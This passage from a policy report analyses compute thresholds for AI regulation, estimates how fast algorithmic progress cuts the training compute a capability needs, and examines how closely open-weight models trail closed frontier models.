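Mueller also rejects much of the first premise. In *The Myth of AGI* he attributes the fear of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks, to three related fallacies. If he is right about superintelligence, MIRI's main reason for a halt disappears. Yet his institute accepts that a model able to find weaknesses in software poses real cybersecurity risks. That ability could well come to require little computing power, as the argument describes.

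### Whether training compute measures danger

MIRI's team doubts that anyone knows the right threshold, but it still uses training compute to decide which runs to stop. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues that training compute is a poor guide to risk at any threshold. She points out that neither the EU nor the American government explained why it chose its number (10²⁵ FLOP for the EU and 10²⁶ for the US).

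Much of Hooker's evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Over two years, the best scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77%. Hooker attributes such gains to cleaner data and better methods, many of which, such as distillation and letting a model search for information, add little to the FLOP count. A count of training operations also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer a question.

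These comparisons are weak evidence about compute because they are based only on parameter counts. Training compute also depends on the amount of text, so training an 8-billion-parameter model on 22 times as much text takes as many operations as training a 176-billion-parameter one. Some of the small models may have needed much more compute to train than their size suggests.

Hooker's example from biology is more persuasive. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold but did not appear to pose a clearly different risk from earlier models. Galactica-120B could also model biological sequences, but the lower threshold would probably not have covered it because most of its training data was not biological. A developer could therefore avoid the lower threshold by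 keeping biological data below half of the training data.

Hooker took the argument further in a 2025 essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. According to the summary in Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026), formulas that relate compute to performance reliably predict only a model's error in pre-training, not what the model will be able to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more positive about compute, finding that a tenfold increase in training compute has tended to improve performance by a predictable amount across models whose sizes span six orders of magnitude. But it also warns that the pattern could break at larger scales and that better technical scores may not bring matching economic value. OpenAI, for instance, withdrew GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as the formulas implied.

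Supporters of thresholds can accept most of this and still want them as a first filter. A threshold is only needed to identify which developers must test their models and report the results. If a harmless model exceeds it, the result is some unnecessary testing. New capabilities have mostly come from the largest training runs, so a threshold based on the size of the run will catch many of the models that governments most need to examine.

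Hooker would object that the filter misses some models. It also gives developers a reason to stay just below the threshold. In one example from Ansari, a company trains a large model above the threshold, never releases it, and distils it into a smaller model below the threshold, which it sells. A rule that covered unreleased models would catch the large model if someone knew it existed. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the smaller one would disrupt a lot of harmless academic and business work.

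Hooker would replace the fixed number with a threshold that moves automatically to a chosen percentile of each year's models, and would combine compute with several measures of performance in a risk index. This would keep domestic rules up to date, but the threshold would rise as models improve, so a model dangerous enough to be caught one year could go unexamined a few years later. A risk index could keep a fixed standard, but inspectors can only measure the performance of a model they know about. Although counting chips or operations is imperfect, it can alert inspectors to a training run before there is a finished model to test.

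### Questions that divide the forecasts

The two forecasts part on these questions of fact:

- How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall, and would a limit on large training runs slow the fall?
- How long do smaller developers and open-weight models take to match the leaders?
- How far can a modest model improve by using more computation on each answer?
- Can developers spread a frontier training run over many distant sites, or over computers that volunteers own?
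- Will dangerous training continue to need specialised chips that only a few companies make?
- For which dangers can defenders prepare before the capability becomes cheap?

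## How fast algorithms reduce the computation a capability needs

By different estimates, the compute needed for a given capability falls 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. If a capability first required one of the largest training runs, a small data centre could reproduce it after about eighteen months at the fastest rate, but only after more than a decade at the slowest. The data behind these estimates are limited, and researchers have used the term "algorithmic progress" to mean several different things.

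### How researchers measure it

Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so researchers infer it from the improvement in AI models that extra compute does not explain. They need each model's training compute, release date and performance, but developers often keep the training compute secret.

The simplest way to measure how fast the required compute falls is to choose a fixed score on a test and find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. Researchers plot these models' compute against their release dates and fit a line, whose slope gives the yearly fall. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image classifiers in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

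Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the share of progress credited to better algorithms, rather than to more compute, depends on the target score researchers choose. Early methods could reach an easy score with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to add little. For a hard score, early methods might have needed an almost unlimited amount of compute, so algorithms get nearly all the credit.

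The alternative is to fit a formula to many models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute in FLOP, k is how strongly the score rises with compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same score with exp(Δb / k) times less compute. Small errors in k have large effects. If b rises by 0.3, a k of 0.20 gives a 4.5-fold fall and a k of 0.12 gives a 12-fold one.

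### Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier

Aaron Scher of MIRI's governance team distinguishes catch-up progress from progress at the frontier in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability. Progress at the frontier is the gain in capability that leading developers get from better methods on a given budget.

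Researchers can observe catch-up progress because someone eventually trains a model that matches an earlier one with less compute. Measuring frontier progress would require an experiment that nobody has run, such as training a model with 2012 methods and 2025 compute, so researchers have to train small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because followers can copy methods and distil stronger models, and they know from the start that the goal is achievable. But Hernandez and Brown give a reason the frontier might move faster. Before anyone has a capability, existing methods might need an astronomical amount of compute to reach it, so the advances that first make it possible could reduce the compute needed by far more than any saving researchers measure afterwards.

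Catch-up progress is the relevant rate for estimating how long a dangerous capability will stay confined to large facilities, but many forecasts use a figure of threefold a year from a study of pre-training.

### Three estimates

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collected over 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula that separates the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. The compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which is about a 2.8-fold fall each year.

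Anson Ho, the first author, has since become less confident in this figure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he uses updated data to give a much wider interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. He also accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that the formula assumes every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. That assumption is clearly false, and the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

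The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues uses newer models and a broader measure of capability. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. To get a longer record, Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, which lets them compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share their methods and data and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year (exp(0.297 / 0.168)). Taken separately, two of the families give fivefold and fourfold reductions, while the third, Llama 3.1, gives twentyfold. The full range of uncertainty runs from no improvement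 to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it.

They also tracked the models with the best methods at each date, whether or not these were the most capable. That raised the estimate to ninefold a year, with a range of threefold to fortyfold.

Scher returned to the simpler method of fitting lines to the data. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averaged ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. At every fifth point on the index, he measured how quickly the least compute used to reach that score had fallen. The median decline was 16-fold a year. The average was 57-fold when he gave more weight to the scores where he trusted the data more, and he rounds this to 60.

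As a check, Scher compared two Chinese models released seven and a half months apart. Qwen3-30B-A3B performed better than Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, which corresponds to a roughly fortyfold reduction in the compute needed per year. However, the newer model costs more to run because it writes much more text for each answer.

The main weakness of Scher's method is that a single unusual model can determine the estimated rate. Results for individual capability levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The highest came at 45 points, where Grok 3 was the first model to reach that score. About a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it with around a tenth of the compute, and Scher acknowledges that methods had not improved tenfold in a week. When he removed Grok 3 and another suspect model, the average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold.

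Scher's overall estimate for catch-up progress is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. One critic in the comments considered the method unreliable but made a similar forecast, predicting that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold over the following year.

### Better data, borrowed skill and one-off gains

In all three estimates, algorithmic progress includes anything that improves a model without adding to its recorded compute. Much of that progress may come from better training data. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, and an experiment published in September 2026 supports it.

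Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published training method and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, while replacing the method reduced it 3.7-fold. Making both changes reduced it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, which is a third of the reduction expected if the two gains multiplied.

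This is the lowest of the recent estimates, and it is probably too low for frontier models. Patel and Han's largest run used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the 10²⁴ that MIRI's draft treaty would allow. They left out reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which they credit with many of the gains since 2024. They also left out synthetic data and text from new sources. On the other hand, clean data may matter less for large models, which can absorb a lot of poor text. Most of their datasets were also selected from the same web crawl, and developers cannot keep improving data this way indefinitely.

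Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger one, makes the reduction in compute harder to measure. DistilBERT, an early example in Ho's Epoch AI essay, kept 97% of the performance of a larger model called BERT with 3% of the training compute, but the 3% does not include the compute used to train BERT. Ho and colleagues therefore try to exclude distilled models in their 2025 paper, although developers often do not disclose whether they used distillation. Scher includes them because followers will in practice learn from whatever models exist. That is the right choice for estimating how quickly a capability spreads, as long as followers have access to a stronger model. A developer without that access would need more compute than Scher estimates.

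Scher's data also cover the years when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Ho's essay cites an estimate that this change improved results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. A single tenfold gain within a two-year period multiplies the annual rate by 3.2. Without it, a rate of 16-fold a year would be fivefold. Scher replies that reasoning is a real advance, like earlier breakthroughs. He is right about the past, but his rate will continue only if developers make advances of similar size every couple of years. Reasoning models also use more computation per answer, which none of these estimates count.

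Developers may also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would make newer models look more efficient than they are on untested tasks.

Several estimates of algorithmic progress are around threefold or fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues with a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and with a study of prices by Hans Gundlach and others. The price study found that a given level of performance became five to ten times cheaper each year, or about three times cheaper when the study counted only open models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the price study measures the cost of running a model and the 2024 paper measures the computation needed to train one.

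Ho's own best guess is that better algorithms reduce the computation a capability needs tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. This estimate covers all stages of training. He adds that he might give a different number on another day.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The usual estimates assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach's team tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by trying to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies between 2012 and 2023.

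They first trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones. Most of the changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They then measured a total improvement of 7.9-fold over an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold. Even when they included other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, they could explain a gain of only about 76-fold.

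To see whether the gains grow with scale, the team trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to about 20 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Removing the improvements made to Transformers since 2017 did not change how performance grew with compute, so those improvements appear to save about the same proportion of compute at every size.

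The team extended the trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching to Transformers reduces the computation needed 352-fold. Another 3.7-fold reduction comes from a 2022 finding that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Both changes save proportionally more in larger training runs. With the smaller improvements included, the total reduction is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

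The result means that measured progress can come from scaling up an existing method. If developers stopped inventing new methods but kept training larger Transformers, the team projects that their advantage over LSTMs would grow by about 63% a year, even though they would have made no progress over the Transformers already in use.

The paper concludes that better algorithms have helped small actors much less than most forecasts assume. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, they reduced the compute needed perhaps 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give for hardware. But a single H100 performs 10¹⁶ operations in under half a minute, and the developers who matter for verification are small only compared with the leaders. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is about 75 times as large as the largest scale in the paper's extrapolation, and big enough to get most of the benefit the paper describes. The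 finding is therefore good evidence that hobbyists have gained little from better algorithms, but weak evidence that the same would be true of a government or company with a few hundred chips.

The LSTM experiments also stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the team extrapolated their trend more than 100,000-fold. A better-tuned LSTM could narrow the gap. The experiments did not vary the training data, and the history stops in 2023. Ho finds the argument plausible but does not think it explains everything, because models improved after 2023 without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains those improvements more easily.

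Scale dependence could still limit catch-up progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Better algorithms then help only developers whose T is larger than A. Suppose a developer first reaches a capability of 100 with A = 1 and T = 100. If A rises to 10, the compute needed to reach that capability falls tenfold, to T = 10. Further increases in A cannot reduce it more, because at T = 9 the capability cannot exceed 81.

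Real algorithms are unlikely to behave so simply, and the same paper offers another explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large training runs because their employers kept building larger clusters. If so, a limit on large runs could lead them to look for methods that suit small ones.

### What the leading laboratories disclosed in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, which gives a rare series of measurements of the company's own models. It reports their log-perplexity after pre-training, which is another name for loss, so lower is better. The values were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that the test data came from OpenAI's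 internal code.

The improvement was uneven. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, then fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. He also reports doubts about the measurements, including whether OpenAI corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

A larger training run lowers loss even if algorithms stay the same, so a fall in loss alone doesn't show that algorithms have improved. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The curve shows that pre-training has sped up at one company, but not how much less compute an older capability now needs.

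Loss also doesn't measure most of what happens after pre-training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, made this objection in a reply on 4 December, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarises in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same pre-training loss, but they score 130 and 140 on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 are further apart, at 127 and 142.5, though each has a loss of about 0.904. An estimate based on loss, such as the 2024 one, would show no progress between the models in either pair.

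Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. A year earlier, xAI had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4. Anthropic's most capable models may be exceptions, but this is still some of the best evidence from 2026 that strong models can be trained with much less computation than the largest runs use. Many of these models would fall under the Californian threshold.

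### From 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP

In the earlier example, a dangerous capability first appears in a training run the size of Grok 4's. Reproducing it with 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 290 H100s could perform in a hundred days, requires a 500-fold reduction in the computation needed. If that computation falls by a factor of g each year, the reduction takes log 500 / log g years.

| Yearly fall | Where the rate comes from | Years to 10²⁶ FLOP | Years to 10²⁵ FLOP | Years to 10²⁴ FLOP |
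|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han, small models, pre-training only | 3.6 | 8.7 | 13.8 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues (2024), pre-training only | 1.5 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues (2025), most capable models | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess, all training | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 16-fold | Scher, median for catch-up | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 60-fold | Scher, weighted average for catch-up | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

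The rates from the 2025 paper and from Scher's data cover more recent periods than the 3-fold rate and include at least some gains from post-training, so rates of 6-fold to 16-fold are a more sensible basis for planning. They imply about two to three and a half years. The 60-fold rate depends heavily on a few unusual models.

The starting estimate of the compute a capability requires can matter as much as the rate at which that requirement falls. According to Ho, OpenAI's GPT-5 performed similarly to Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute, about a month after Grok 4 came out. A more likely explanation than faster algorithms is that xAI used more compute than the capability required, since algorithmic progress alone would have to cut the requirement 5¹²-fold, or 244 million-fold, a year. If the true requirement was 10²⁶ FLOP from the start, the wait no longer includes the years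 in the third column, and at 3-fold a year the requirement falls to 10²⁴ FLOP in 4.2 years instead of 5.7.

By one measure, most of the reduction has already happened. In Scher's full dataset, Grok 4 was the first model to score 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, in July 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp passed that score twelve weeks later, in September, with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute. Better methods account for only part of that difference, because Grok 4 was inefficient and DeepSeek may have benefited from stronger models' outputs. The index also averages ten benchmarks, so two models with the same score can differ greatly in a particular skill. A government worried about help with biological weapons, for example, would need to know how fast compute requirements fall for that skill, and none of these studies measures it.

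The calculation also assumes a steady rate of decline throughout the 500-fold reduction. Most of Scher's trend lines for levels above 25 points cover less than a year of data, so a wait of two years or more goes beyond what he observed. Catch-up may be fastest at first, while followers copy known methods and remove obvious waste, and then slow as they approach a minimum amount of computation that depends on how much the model has to learn. If developers stop expanding their training runs, they may also discover fewer new methods. But another breakthrough as large as reasoning models would shorten the wait.

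### Whether AI research assistants change the rate

AI systems now help find better methods. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 35% of tasks launching them. OpenAI says that people remain central to the research.

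These figures show that agents can do more of the work, but not that efficiency is improving faster. OpenAI credits automation with only part of the improvement in its loss curve. Pachocki expects more, and thinks AI-driven research could bring a surge of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, because simple ideas in the field have often gone unnoticed for years and something similar has just happened in mathematics. After OpenAI upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model began to solve long-open problems.

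Better data may be especially easy for AI systems to find. Patel and Han report a suggestion from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that an automated researcher could improve a collection of text by training small models on different selections from it and keeping the selection that works best. But a model that has to learn a job from examples may need data that nobody has collected yet. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that such shortages would slow an acceleration in AI progress but not stop it.

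A shortage of compute is a stronger objection. If the benefits of the best methods appear only in large training runs, a thousand automated researchers with a small cluster would have trouble finding those methods and might dismiss a good idea because it fails in a small test. In the extreme case above, where capability equals min(A, T) × T, a sudden leap in A has a limited effect until developers have the compute to use it.

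Economists summarise the question in one number, the returns to research. If doubling all the research effort to date doubles algorithmic efficiency, the returns are 1. Above 1, AI systems that do the research could improve themselves faster and faster, and below 1 the process slows down. According to Ho, existing estimates fall on both sides of 1. Many of them assume that efficiency grows threefold a year, and these estimates would be higher if the true rate is tenfold. But they also count gains from larger training runs as the result of research, and correcting this would lower the estimates.

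Ho thinks a runaway acceleration is less likely than he did before he looked into it, but he still gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency within a year. At that rate, the 500-fold reduction in the example would take six and a half months.

Faster research at the leading laboratories would reduce the computation other developers need only after a delay. A method that OpenAI's agents discover helps other developers only once OpenAI publishes it, someone leaks it, or a competitor discovers it independently. Epoch AI expects the companies with the most compute to gain most from AI-assisted research, since they can run more copies of the best models. In that case, frontier progress would speed up first, and catch-up progress would follow when the methods spread.

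## How soon smaller models and smaller developers catch up

As training becomes more efficient, other developers can reproduce an old capability with less compute. They can catch up faster when a company releases the parameters (weights) of a model it has trained, because then they don't have to train anything. By most 2026 measurements, the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

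### How a small model matches a larger one

One way to help a small model catch up with larger ones is to train it on much more text than would be economical if training were the only cost. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard formula for a model's error, L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β), where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments.

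Suppose that α and β are both one third, roughly in line with published estimates, and that a developer starts with the combination of model size and data that reaches a given error with the least compute. The two terms are then equal. A model half the size can reach the same error with 2.5 times the data, which takes 23% more compute. A model a quarter of the size needs 14 times the data and 3.6 times the compute. At an eighth of the size, the first term alone equals the original total error, so no amount of data is enough.

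Developers accept the extra training cost because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per active parameter (one the model uses on a given token) has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent open-weight models use about 20 times the ratio that the 2022 Chinchilla study found to need the least training compute. On the assumptions above, a model trained at this higher ratio would be about a third the size of an equally capable model trained at the Chinchilla ratio, and would take twice the compute to train.

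Extended training doesn't require anyone to have built a large model first. It also makes the training run bigger, so inspectors are more likely to notice it.

Distillation depends on an earlier, stronger model. In the original method, a small model learns to reproduce the probabilities that the stronger model gives to every possible next token, so the small model's developer needs detailed access to the stronger one. Developers now also use the word to mean training on text that a stronger model has written, which any paying customer can collect.

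In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used this looser method to train several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on the outputs of its reasoning model, R1. Epoch AI compares their scores on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
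| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of it on the other two tests. Epoch AI would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities. Xiao and colleagues found that models made by shrinking a larger one usually perform worse for their size than the original.

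Distillation takes little computation. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 requires about 4 billion tokens of text. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on that much text once takes about 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a server with eight H100s could finish in little more than a day. But Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba had already used about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 5,000 times as much, to train a Qwen model of that size. DeepSeek's small models therefore depended on two earlier training runs, R1's and Alibaba's.

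The remaining method is better data and post-training (the stages after pre-training), which can raise a model's scores a lot without making it larger. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B correctly answered 47% of the questions in GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, in September 2024. Ten months later, EXAONE 4.0 32B, a reasoning model of about the same size from LG, correctly answered 74%.

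Developers can do some of this work without a stronger model, by filtering web text with simple tools or training a model on problems whose answers a program can check. Synthetic text, however, often comes from a stronger model, and developers may also use one to grade or select their data. Most new small models probably combine filtered text, checkable problems and synthetic text, but their developers seldom disclose the proportions. It is therefore impossible to tell from a small model's scores alone how much it depended on someone else's large training run.

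### The densing law

Xiao and colleagues combine all these gains in one measure, capability density. They estimate how many parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's performance, then divide that by the given model's actual parameter count. A model with 2 billion parameters that performs like a 4-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

"Densing Law of LLMs" measured 29 open-weight models on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The highest density, meaning capability per parameter, doubled about every 3.3 months, or grew roughly twelvefold a year. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B was released four months after Mistral-7B and matched its performance with 35% of the parameters.

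This "densing law" describes the size of models and is much less informative about the compute needed to train them. Xiao and colleagues assume that the reference model trains on one trillion tokens, so a small model trained on ten trillion gets a higher density even if its methods are no better. They also studied only models that had not been through post-training, and tested them on benchmarks that leading models have since nearly mastered.

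If the trend continued, a capability that needs 1.6 trillion parameters today would need 40 billion in about a year and a half, which is about the most that one top-of-the-line gaming graphics card can hold.

### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by four months on average. The estimate uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI measured the time since the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

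To allow for uncertain scores, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on resampled data. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. Noisy data make that test easier to pass. When it instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested open models on cyberattacks, one of the clearest cases of a dangerous capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares models on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from four months earlier.

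The main simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it comes from a smaller set of tests. The simulated networks also have no active defenders, unlike many real ones. AISI's own tests in 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months, for the newer GLM-5.3, suggests the gap may not have narrowed further.

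All these lags measure the age of closed models that open models have already matched. Open models may take more or less time to match today's best closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the leading closed model already scored 60. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in cyber capability that two closed models made in April 2026.

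Running the best open models takes a server, but smaller ones fit on a gaming graphics card. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on one Nvidia RTX 5090, a card that cost under $2,500, were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. It included only models that fit entirely in the card's memory with each parameter compressed to 4 bits, and compared their trend with the leading models' trend. The lag was 6 to 7 months on three sets of test questions and 12 months on LM Arena, where people choose between two models' answers.

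The calculation allows for about 8,000 tokens of text in memory at once, but reasoning models often write 20,000. Holding that much text would reduce the largest model the card could fit from about 40 billion parameters to 25 billion.

Epoch AI's data stop in August 2025, and the lag may have grown since. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman forecast that a model as good as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027. That would be about two years after the release of the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched in AISI's tests. This is only one person's forecast, though he called it conservative.

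### What benchmark scores hide

Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and a company that wants to show it has caught up has a strong incentive to do so. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) checked for this when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some whose questions are not public.

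| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME, public) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond, public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified, public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Translating programs (PortBench, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, partly private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

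On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's full set, it was about eight months behind and performed like GPT-5. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also concludes that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. Doubling Epoch AI's estimate of four months also gives eight months, though the two estimates cover different models. The essay adds that testers sometimes run open models through outside hosting companies whose versions may perform worse, which would exaggerate the gap.

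Small models also know fewer facts. A small network can learn a general method for solving equations, but it has to store each isolated fact, such as the founding year of an obscure museum, separately. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), a preprint from the company Pine AI, cites estimates that models store only 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Li gave models roughly 1,300 questions, many of them about little-known places and researchers, and found that the number of parameters predicted their scores well. Across 100 open-weight models, newer models knew no more than older ones of the same size, and the data clearly ruled out improvement at the rate of the densing law.

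A model with a search engine or a library of documents can look up many of the facts it lacks. Missing knowledge therefore hinders an attacker mainly in fields where the important details are hard to find in writing. It does little to limit attacks on software, because the model can read the code it is attacking.

Another test is whether open models are useful in real work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement over its scores. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, another Chinese model, can do many of the coding jobs that have made Anthropic so much money. If they are right, benchmarks overstated how close open models were to closed models by more in early 2025 than in mid-2026.

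### Falling prices and rising costs

*The Price of Progress* (Hans Gundlach and others, 2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, but that much of the progress at the top came from models that cost more to use.

Both can be true because they concern different levels of performance. Suppose the best available model solves a problem for $100, and the price of that performance falls fivefold a year. A year later, the same problem costs $20 to solve. But by then a new best model may solve a harder problem that no cheaper model can solve. If that costs $200, the best available result costs twice as much as it did a year earlier.

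AISI's tests show how quickly lower levels of capability get cheaper. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek, released five months later, cost $0.28. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are based on advertised prices, so the differences partly reflect each company's profit margin.

Staying ahead has become far more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to a rate of almost $40 billion a year in late 2026. That is about $110 million a day, roughly as much as Z.ai's entire revenue in 2025, which CAISI puts at $105 million. Developers with far less money can therefore stay within months of the leaders, at least while the leaders sell access to their models and others publish their methods.

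### DeepSeek's training costs and its 2026 models

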